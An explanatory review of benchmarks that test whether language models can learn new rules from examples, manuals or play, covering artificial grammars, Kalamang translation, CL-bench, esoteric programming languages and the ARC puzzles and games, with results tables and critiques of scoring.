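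The models received only valid strings, without instructions. The researchers then checked whether a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings one edit away from being valid. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores from prompting varied much more. With up to 32 examples, Qwen models averaged 0.78 and Llama 3 models averaged 0.59. Size did not reliably predict performance, since a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did better than a Llama model with 8 billion. Three models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, came close to their fine-tuned scores through prompting alone.

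The researchers also changed one to five of the grammar's rules and tested models on the resulting languages. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well, and both transferred only to the nearest language. De Wynter varies distance differently, by keeping the rule and changing the items. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would not be expected to prefer strings that follow a different one, so failing on the distant languages does not show that a model failed to learn the original.

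They wrote the same grammar in digits, in Latin letters and in tokens that rarely appeared in the training data. Fine-tuning worked with all three, but prompting worked worst with the rare tokens. This is their most useful finding for designing tests, because testers often choose strange symbols to make sure that a task is new, and the symbols themselves may lower the score. De Wynter's reversal task used symbols such as "gfx", "ltintprk" and a shrugging emoticon, which may partly explain its low score. De Wynter considers this less important, because the gaps between models narrowed as the number of examples grew.

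### What reasoning models do with invented rules

De Wynter expected reasoning models to do better on these tasks but remain inconsistent. Altered arithmetic gives the clearest evidence that they do better. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) took sums from GSM8K and changed the rules in nine ways, such as making "+" mean "×", reversing the digits or adding a constant to every result. If the constant is 5, the prompt might contain "15 + 4 = 24" and "8 − 5 = 8", and the model has to apply the same change to a new sum.

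| Model | 0 examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |

The zero-shot scores of about 20% come from questions where ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 when "+" means "×". Without those questions, no model scored above 0.4% zero-shot, so almost all of a model's few-shot score on the rest must come from the examples. GPT-5's score is therefore much better evidence of learning from a prompt than a high score on film reviews. Its lead over the other models can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the models also differ in size and age.

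O'Brien and colleagues also ran the test with the rule stated in the prompt, a condition missing from GPT-3's scrambling tasks. Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7% when the prompt explained the rule and gave no examples, 30 points more than with 512 examples and no explanation. It could apply most of the rules once it was told them, so its main difficulty was finding them from examples. A few examples can also fit more than one rule, as in the parity prompt, so the researchers checked whether an answer marked wrong followed from a different rule that fitted all the examples.

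Earlier reasoning models did poorly on harder rules. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gave models pairs of strings and asked for the rules that turned one into the other, such as "a becomes b after a b". Each set of rules defined a function from one of three classes, and known algorithms can always recover the rules for these classes from a suitable sample. In tests with a four-letter alphabet and three rules that each depended on up to four letters, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 63% to 73% of the individual rules, compared with 10% to 17% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini's full set of rules reproduced all the pairs for only 10% of functions in two of the classes and 30% in the third. The other five models never reproduced all the pairs.

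The prompts in that test were long. For one class, the smallest sufficient sample contains every string of up to four letters, or 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pairs, and the researchers supplied twice as many. Adding more new pairs made the results worse, although extra evidence should not hurt a learner. Repeating the same pairs did much less damage, so prompt length was not the main cause. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their failures are weak evidence about the much stronger reasoning models that followed.

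Longer reasoning does not always help. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that on tasks where examples define a pattern, reasoning models used 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models answering directly and did the same or worse. The paper suggests that written reasoning moves the answer further from the examples. This differs from the results for altered arithmetic, perhaps because writing out steps helps more with a multi-step calculation than with continuing a visible pattern.

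Even in recent models, a right answer may not mean that the model found the rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) placed models in text games with hidden rules and measured separately whether they succeeded and whether they could identify the rule. Some models, most visibly Google's Gemini, often succeeded while scoring near zero on identifying the rule, and did better than people who understood it equally badly. On one task, success correlated with the model's tendency to copy from the prompt, but not with how much of the rule the prompt had revealed.

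### General ability or odd skill

Invented tasks let the tester set the rule, the items and their distance from the examples exactly, and a program can generate a new test whenever an old one leaks. Tests built from film reviews have neither advantage.

Invented tasks are rarely entirely new. De Wynter's tasks are standard problems from computer science, and altered arithmetic combines familiar operations. A model that solves them has shown that it can find which known operations explain a set of examples. This is a form of generalisation, but the model has not learned a skill from nothing. Some prior knowledge is unavoidable. When de Wynter ran five of the tasks on a Qwen model with random weights, the model scored zero on all five, however many examples it was given.

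GPT-3 scored 67% on one scrambling task and under 1% on another, so its average over all five such tasks depends mostly on which distortions the researchers picked. Grid puzzles reduce this problem by using a newly invented rule for each item.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on some altered arithmetic rules to test whether practice would help with others, as it should if these tests measure a general ability to infer rules. The models improved modestly on the rules they had practised, but not meaningfully on most of the others. Models adapted for mathematics did no better. The general 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved with more examples, but the mathematical version barely did. Skill at one kind of altered arithmetic seems fairly specific, at least in these smaller models.

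Artificial tasks may also understate what models can do with ordinary language, where meaning helps them guess a rule from few examples. For this reason, De Wynter warns against extending the results to tasks in ordinary language. Ghosh and colleagues got different results when they repeated their comparison of fine-tuning and prompting on a dataset of sentence pairs. Fine-tuning again beat prompting on items like the examples, but it also won on items from a different source, where the two had been equal on artificial languages. They attribute the difference to contamination and loosely defined sources in the natural data, problems that artificial tasks were meant to avoid.

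## Tests that supply a manual or rulebook

Testers can also supply new knowledge as a document, such as a grammar book, a set of regulations or a technical manual. The document states the rules, so the model doesn't have to infer them from examples, but it still has to find and apply the relevant ones. In O'Brien and colleagues' altered arithmetic, stating the rule helped Qwen2.5 72B far more than 512 examples did. Those rules were short, whereas the documents in the tests below often run to tens of thousands of words.

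### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

The Kalamang language has almost no presence on the web, so a language model is unlikely to have learned it in training. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The model receives a linguist's grammar of the language and has to translate new sentences. According to *Cartridges* (2025), it also receives a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with translations.

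The first results suggested that a model could learn to translate by reading about a language, but a grammar book also contains many translated example sentences. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated these examples from the grammatical explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows the model's scores on chrF++, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a human one.

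| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentence pairs for each word in the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Book's sentence pairs, word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
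| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

When translating into English, models did as well with the translated examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, they scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word breakdown of each sentence. A short prompt with a few well-chosen sentence pairs worked better than the whole book for translation into Kalamang and used less than 1% of the tokens.

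The explanations alone still doubled the zero-shot score into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the many Kalamang words the explanations quote. Across all their prompts, the score rose linearly with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared somewhere in the prompt, and the explanations had no significant further effect. The fit has only one data point for each kind of prompt, so it might not detect a small benefit from the grammar.

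They also fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's sentence pairs, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. The grammar book lowered Gemini's score on Guarani, a language it could already translate to some extent, from 26.6 to 22.2.

Explanations might matter more for a task about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to label the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and grammatical functions. It labelled 45.4% correctly with the translated examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The best result, 46.1%, came from adding a structured summary of the language's grammatical features to the examples. The test had only 447 words, so chance could explain the 0.7-point gain over the examples alone. The summary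 also gave the best results when Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

Aycock and colleagues also say that the original test used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person who provided the human comparison could have learned from the test sentences while translating them.

The Kalamang test was largely a few-shot test with a very long prompt. Gemini could only have learned the words from the prompt, but it learned them mainly from sentence pairs. This result comes from a fast, inexpensive 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about whether today's reasoning models can use a grammar. Researchers now tend to treat the test as a measure of how well models handle long inputs, and *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists it with benchmarks of that kind.

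### CL-bench and its three kinds of new content

CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, uses 500 documents from many fields rather than a grammar book for one language. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call each document a context and attach an average of 3.8 tasks to it, for a total of 1,899. Experts took about 20 hours to write each context and its tasks. The input averages 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000, and about half the tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

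The experts used three methods to keep the answers out of models' training data. They invented some material, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country. They altered real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions. They also used real documents that were very recent or obscure, such as manuals for newly released products.

Altered manuals and rulebooks give the clearest evidence that a model is following the document, because a model that relies on its training will give the wrong answer, as it would with reversed labels. Recent and obscure documents are the least reliable safeguard against memorised answers, since later models may train on them.

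Dou and colleagues removed the documents to check that the tasks depended on them, and a model then solved under 1% of the tasks. This shows that the documents are necessary, but not that everything in them is new to the model. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, 16.6 on average, and many criteria concern details that a model could not guess. One published criterion requires the production budget of a *Star Wars* film "as stated in Source 1", so a model could know the budget from training and still fail the task without the document.

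Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average when given the documents. The table shows the results for five of them, all set to reason before answering.

| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Finding patterns in data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
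| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to discover a rule from data than to apply one stated in the document. The averages support this, but GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score. The low scores in the last column come mainly from observational records and simulated environments, so the type of material may matter as much as the type of reasoning.

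*CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up from the same groups, uses messier material, such as group chats and records of everyday activity. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Neither benchmark has human scores for comparison. Dou and colleagues did not test people on CL-bench, partly because the experts who wrote the documents could not fairly take the test and people without a background in the field might not understand the documents.

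### Why models fail CL-bench tasks

One CL-bench document describes the software for a fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but the plan it offered left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four criteria and scored zero for the task.

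Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that near misses are common. GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and would have scored about 37% if those had counted as solved.

All-or-nothing scoring makes small lapses expensive. If a model meets each criterion with probability q, and its failures are independent of one another, it solves a task with n criteria with probability

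qⁿ

If a model meets each of a task's 17 criteria independently with probability q, it solves the task about 17% of the time when q = 0.9 and about 1% when q = 0.76. GPT-5.1's actual solving rate was far above 1% because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Under this formula, a large improvement on individual criteria can still leave the solving rate low.

Zhong and colleagues then sorted the 31,592 criteria by what they measured. They found that 55.4% checked whether the answer followed the document's rules on form, procedure or checks, and 22.6% checked the facts in the answer. The rest were ambiguous. In one of their examples, the document requires a log to show an exact warning whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the warning fails. In 75% of the tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by one criterion, the missed criterion tested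 a rule on form, procedure or checks.

The instructions were part of what the model had to learn, although these failures look like poor instruction-following. Only 23% of the rules could be inferred from the user's request, while 95.5% could be traced to the document or the task. When asked to list the rules from the documents, GPT-5.1 covered 94.4% of those the graders would check, so it had the information but did not reliably use it when answering.

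To test this diagnosis, the researchers had GPT-5.1 list the rules first, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. Its score rose to 28.14%, which they report as the best on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. The extra computation does not explain the gain, because a general critique of the draft with the same amount of computation did not improve the score, and a list of rules from a different task lowered it. None of twelve established methods, including several that help a model search a long document, improved the score by as much as one point.

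Input length probably affects scores too. Every model solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. But longer documents may also have harder tasks. The pattern-finding tasks have the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, and the lowest scores. A tester could separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by adding irrelevant text to the same task and measuring how far the score falls.

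GPT-5.1 met three-quarters of the criteria, and most of its near misses involved rules that it could find when asked, so the failures do not show that models cannot take in new knowledge. But it did not reliably apply everything it had read, which matters to anyone who wants a model to follow a manual.

### When a model marks the answers

Many CL-bench answers are long documents or plans, so a program cannot compare them with a single correct answer. GPT-5.1 marks them, answering yes or no for each criterion. Dou and colleagues checked whether it favoured its own answers by having Claude Opus 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max mark them as well. Both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. People who reviewed 100 of GPT-5.1's markings found over 90% of them accurate.

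Dou and colleagues do not say whether these percentages refer to single criteria or to whole tasks. If they refer to whole tasks, some of the agreement is due to chance, because most answers fail. Two graders who each passed a random 20% of answers would agree 68% of the time. If they refer to single criteria, small errors add up. A grader that wrongly failed 2% of the criteria an answer had met would fail a perfect answer to a task with 17 criteria about 29% of the time. It would also pass some flawed answers, which would partly offset these wrongful fails.

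Changing the grader can change the scores, so results from different studies may not be comparable. *ContextGuard* (2026) uses a different grader and has it judge each criterion several times, so it treats the original scores only as a sign of how hard the benchmark is. The tested model's reasoning setting also affects scores. GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% with low reasoning effort and 23.7% with high.

Another weakness of the public leaderboard is that, according to the *CL-bench* repository, developers run and grade the test themselves, and the organisers then check the results they send in. The research group Epoch AI takes its CL-bench figures from this leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent check. In *Hy3 preview*, Tencent reports that its own newer model has made solid gains in context learning, the ability CL-bench was built to measure.

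LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists only one *CL-bench* score, 20.5% for MiniMax's M3. The benchmark's original low scores are for models from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### The same problems in obscure programming languages

A programming language suits this kind of test because a short manual can define it completely and a computer can check the answers. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used five languages that programmers invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. Unlambda builds programs from a few basic functions.

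The benchmark has 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and a program must pass all six tests for a problem to count as solved. The top models solved all 80 when they wrote in Python or JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five obscure languages, although every prompt included the language's documentation.

Three worked examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, but their published scores work out to a gain of 0.25. Across five models and five languages, the models solved 26 of 2,000 problems without examples and 31 with them. All of the solved problems were in the easiest group.

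Examples can help more when a language resembles one the model knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports that adding a model's own human-checked solutions to the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.67% to 30.82%. Pyth is based on Python, and Sharma and Chopra argue that the examples let models reuse their knowledge of Python. The five languages in their own study have no such link to a language the models know.

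In three of the five conditions, models could try a problem up to five times and received error messages or other feedback after each failure. The highest score, 11.2%, came from GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98 in one of these conditions. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models lacked basic familiarity with the languages and that no prompting method made up for it.

### The same languages with a computer to work on

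Three months later, the same group changed the procedure and got a very different result. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six models as agents that could write files, run commands and see the results. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run its code any number of times but could submit only three programs per problem. After each submission, it received only the number of hidden tests passed, out of six. It received no solved examples.

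| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

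GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 took part in both studies. On these four languages, GPT-5.4 had averaged 1.9% with the documentation alone and 3.1% with three examples. Kimi K2.5 had scored under 1% in both conditions. Access to a computer helped both models, but GPT-5.4 gained far more.

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 by hand. They wrote a Python program that produced the code for them, a technique known as metaprogramming. Brainfuck shows why this helps. The sequence `[->+<]` adds the number in one cell to the next cell. To add it to a cell further along, the programmer has to count the arrows exactly, and one mistake can ruin the rest of the program. A simple Python function can do the counting:

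```
def add(distance):
    return "[-" + ">" * distance + "+" + "<" * distance + "]"

add(1)  produces  [->+<]
add(5)  produces  [->>>>>+<<<<<]
```

On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten 1,884-byte Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed all six tests.

To measure how much the Python generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two best agents to write the code directly. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Performance on Befunge-98 also fell sharply. Generators in other languages also worked. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus 63 with JavaScript generators, and they solved 79 and 55 with Rust.

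The two studies together give five results for GPT-5.4 on the same 80 Brainfuck problems.

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation, one answer | 2 |
| Documentation and three solved examples, one answer | 2 |
| Up to five attempts with feedback from the tests | 5 |
| Agent that writes all the Brainfuck by hand | 29 |
| Agent that may write generators | 79 |

Length limits may explain part of the difference. Both studies capped each response at 32,000 tokens, but an agent can take many turns, and a generator is much shorter than the code it produces. In the one-answer conditions, the model had to fit a long program into a single response without running any of it.

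Weaker agents did not improve much when Sharma and colleagues described the winning strategy to them. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice. When the researchers gave it a small library of working Python functions, with no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the library functions but could not build them from a description. More chances to run code helped only the agents that could already learn from the results.

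### Which condition measures generalisation

Sharma and Chopra's one-answer test measures whether a model can write correct code in a language it has rarely seen, without checking it. The models mostly could not. The test is a poor measure of whether they could learn the language, because a near-zero score could come from not understanding the rules or from losing count of the arrows in a Brainfuck program. GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems instead of 2 when it could run its programs, even though it still had to write all the Brainfuck itself. Much of its original failure was therefore not due to a lack of understanding.

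An agent that works in Python and uses a generator to produce code in the new language still has to get that language's rules right, because otherwise the generated code fails. This answers another objection, that such an agent avoids the new language. The generator only saves it from applying the rules by hand thousands of times. Human programmers do much the same when they write in Python and leave the computer to translate it into machine instructions.

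The agent test is therefore the better measure of whether a system can do useful work in an unfamiliar language, while banning generators gives a better measure of its fluency in that language. Neither measure isolates what the model learned from a single prompt. An agent's weights stay fixed during the test, but it can save a function that works on the tenth problem and use it on the eleventh, so its later scores depend on experience during the test as well as on training.

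The models may have seen these languages in training. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public GitHub repositories tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck, 125 with Whitespace and 11 with Shakespeare. Heavy training on the obscure languages is therefore unlikely, but none of the languages is new, and descriptions of them are public. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out exposure, because the strongest models' training data is secret.

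Rarity also doesn't explain which languages were hard. Sonnet 4.6 solved every Whitespace problem and 70% of the Shakespeare ones but only 15% of those in Brainfuck, which has about 16 times as many repositories as Whitespace. Brainfuck seems to be hard mainly because its programs are long and fragile. The gap in scores between Python and these languages therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the languages are and how difficult they are to use. A tester could separate the two by inventing a language that is as convenient as Python but has new words and rules, and supplying its manual and a program to run it.

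## The ARC puzzles and learning efficiency

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a few-shot test in which every puzzle follows its own invented rule. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, along with the definition of intelligence that its design is based on.

### Skill and the efficiency of gaining it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by supplying enough training data or building knowledge of the task into the system. He instead defined intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skill in unfamiliar situations, given its prior knowledge and limited experience (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026).

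Suppose two systems both sort film reviews by a new rule with 90% accuracy, one after 5,000 labelled examples and the other after 20. They are equally skilled, but the second learned more efficiently, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge. Examples seen in training also count as experience, as in Li and Flanigan's way of counting shots.

ARC tries to control both experience and prior knowledge. It limits experience of each puzzle to a few demonstrations, and the puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four. The puzzles should also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise build the solutions into it.

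The first two versions of ARC score a system by the percentage of puzzles it solves and do not calculate efficiency. The score measures learning efficiency only to the extent that the system started with little relevant experience, which is hard to establish for a language model because of its training text.

### Solving one puzzle

The puzzle below uses a rule from ARC, which Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) discuss in *PotARCin*, but its grids and colours are made up. A dot is a black cell, # is grey, and R, B and Y are red, blue and yellow.

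```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test

. . #      Y Y Y       # . .      R R R       . # .
. # .  →   B B B       . # .  →   B B B       . . #  →  ?
# . .      R R R       # . .      R R R       # . .
```

The first demonstration fits at least two rules. The colour of a row could depend on its height in the grid, with yellow at the top, or on the position of its grey cell. The second demonstration has a red top row, so the colour cannot depend on height. A grey cell on the left therefore means red, one in the middle blue and one on the right yellow. The answer is a blue row, a yellow row and a red row.

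Each puzzle is a separate task, and the median puzzle has three demonstrations. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right, so random guessing almost never works. Filling nine cells at random from ARC's ten colours would produce the right grid once in a billion tries.

Demonstrations never determine a rule completely. The two above, for example, do not show what to do with a grid nine cells wide. One program that generates extra ARC puzzles divides wider rows into three regions and colours each row by the region that contains the odd cell. Beger and colleagues point out that this rule fits the original demonstrations but that a solver would have little reason to infer it.

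### Hidden puzzles and human scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual competition. It publishes some puzzles so people can learn the format and keeps others hidden for scoring. ARC-AGI-1, the original version, has 200 hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles take longer chains of reasoning to solve. It has 120 semi-private puzzles, which the foundation sends to companies' models over the internet, and 120 fully private ones for the competition.

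The foundation often describes its puzzles as 100% solvable by people, but this doesn't mean the average person scores 100%. Two people who attempted the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. Workers recruited online solved an average of 77% of a public set. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but Vahdati and colleagues give the average person's score as 60%. People took about 300 seconds on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

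### The rise on the first two versions

The table's scores for the early models are Chollet's, as quoted by Willison (2024). The spring 2025 score comes from a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Vahdati and colleagues, and those for November 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
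| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | – |
| Spring 2025 | o3, medium effort | – | 3.0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4o had to answer directly from the demonstrations, and they solved almost none of the puzzles. Much better results came from reasoning models, which can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another if it fails. o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using 172 times as much computation as its low-compute setting. Five models now share the top score of 98.5%, so ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes the best ones.

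Early in 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and interpreted this as a fundamental limit on combining several reasoning steps. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two versions were less than three points apart.

Competition entries have also improved quickly, although they must run offline on limited hardware. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24.0% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was 91.25% a year later. Many entries use test-time training, which continues to train the model on each puzzle's demonstrations. This is fine-tuning on a few examples, not in-context learning.

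### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The foundation tells models "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't tell them the rules or what counts as winning. The player has to discover both by playing.

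In one invented level, the screen shows a blue square, a yellow ring and some walls. Pressing each of the five keys once reveals that four move the square and the fifth turns it yellow. The square bounces off the ring while it is blue but can enter once it is yellow, which ends the level. Someone who knew the rules could finish in 8 actions. A typical person, who has to explore, needs 12, and a model that presses keys less purposefully needs 24.

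The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for a level from the human baseline h and the model's number of actions a:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The model in this example scores (12/24)² = 25%. Without the square, it would have scored 50%, which the foundation considered too generous for a model half as efficient as a person. The limit of 1.15 stops a model that finds a loophole on one level from raising its average too much. Thinking and using tools do not count as actions.

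The foundation had ten members of the public try each game without instructions. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it, taking the higher of the two middle counts when an even number finished. The test includes only games that at least two of the ten completed. The baseline therefore reflects only the people who finished each level, and many testers would have scored below 100%.

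Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned earlier. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model scores 100%, 64% and 25% on the first three levels and fails the last two:

game score = (1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25) / 15 ≈ 20%

Another rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games. A model that finished more than half of the levels can therefore score 20%.

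At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. A model that finished only the first of a game's five levels, as efficiently as the baseline, would earn 1/15, or 6.7%, of that game's score. Opus 4.6 could have reached its total by doing this in about one game in 13 and scoring nothing in the others. The same model had solved 68.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### From under 1% to 100%

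GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the next two records, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Scores then rose further but depended heavily on the software the model played through.

In the foundation's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter uses the provider's own software to preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official test.

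The table shows later models under both set-ups. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal and ARC Prize's results page. That page does not state the set-up for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but lists adapter scores for the other models.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
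| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had reported in November that ARC Prize's standard score for Fable 5.2 was 79%. Either figure puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters.

Both scores are informative, as they were for the programming agents that could run their own code. The standard set-up treats every company's model alike, so it is the fairer comparison, but a model can score low on it because it forgets what happened twenty moves earlier. ARC Prize says the adapter adds memory but no hints about the games, so the 100% is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out unfamiliar rules by acting.

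The foundation also tested Opus 4.6 with software that contains strategies for particular games, which researchers at Duke University had developed using a few public games. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game.

The models use actions efficiently but are expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its test runs cost about $26,000 with the standard set-up and $19,000 with the adapter, or roughly $475 and $340 per game if each run covered the 55 semi-private games once. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

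### New puzzles of a familiar kind

The hidden sets protect strongly against item contamination, because a model cannot recite the solution to a puzzle that was never in its training data. ARC Prize argues that the hidden games cannot be memorised. The semi-private sets carry some risk, because companies' servers process them during testing. The private competition puzzles carry much less risk, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2.

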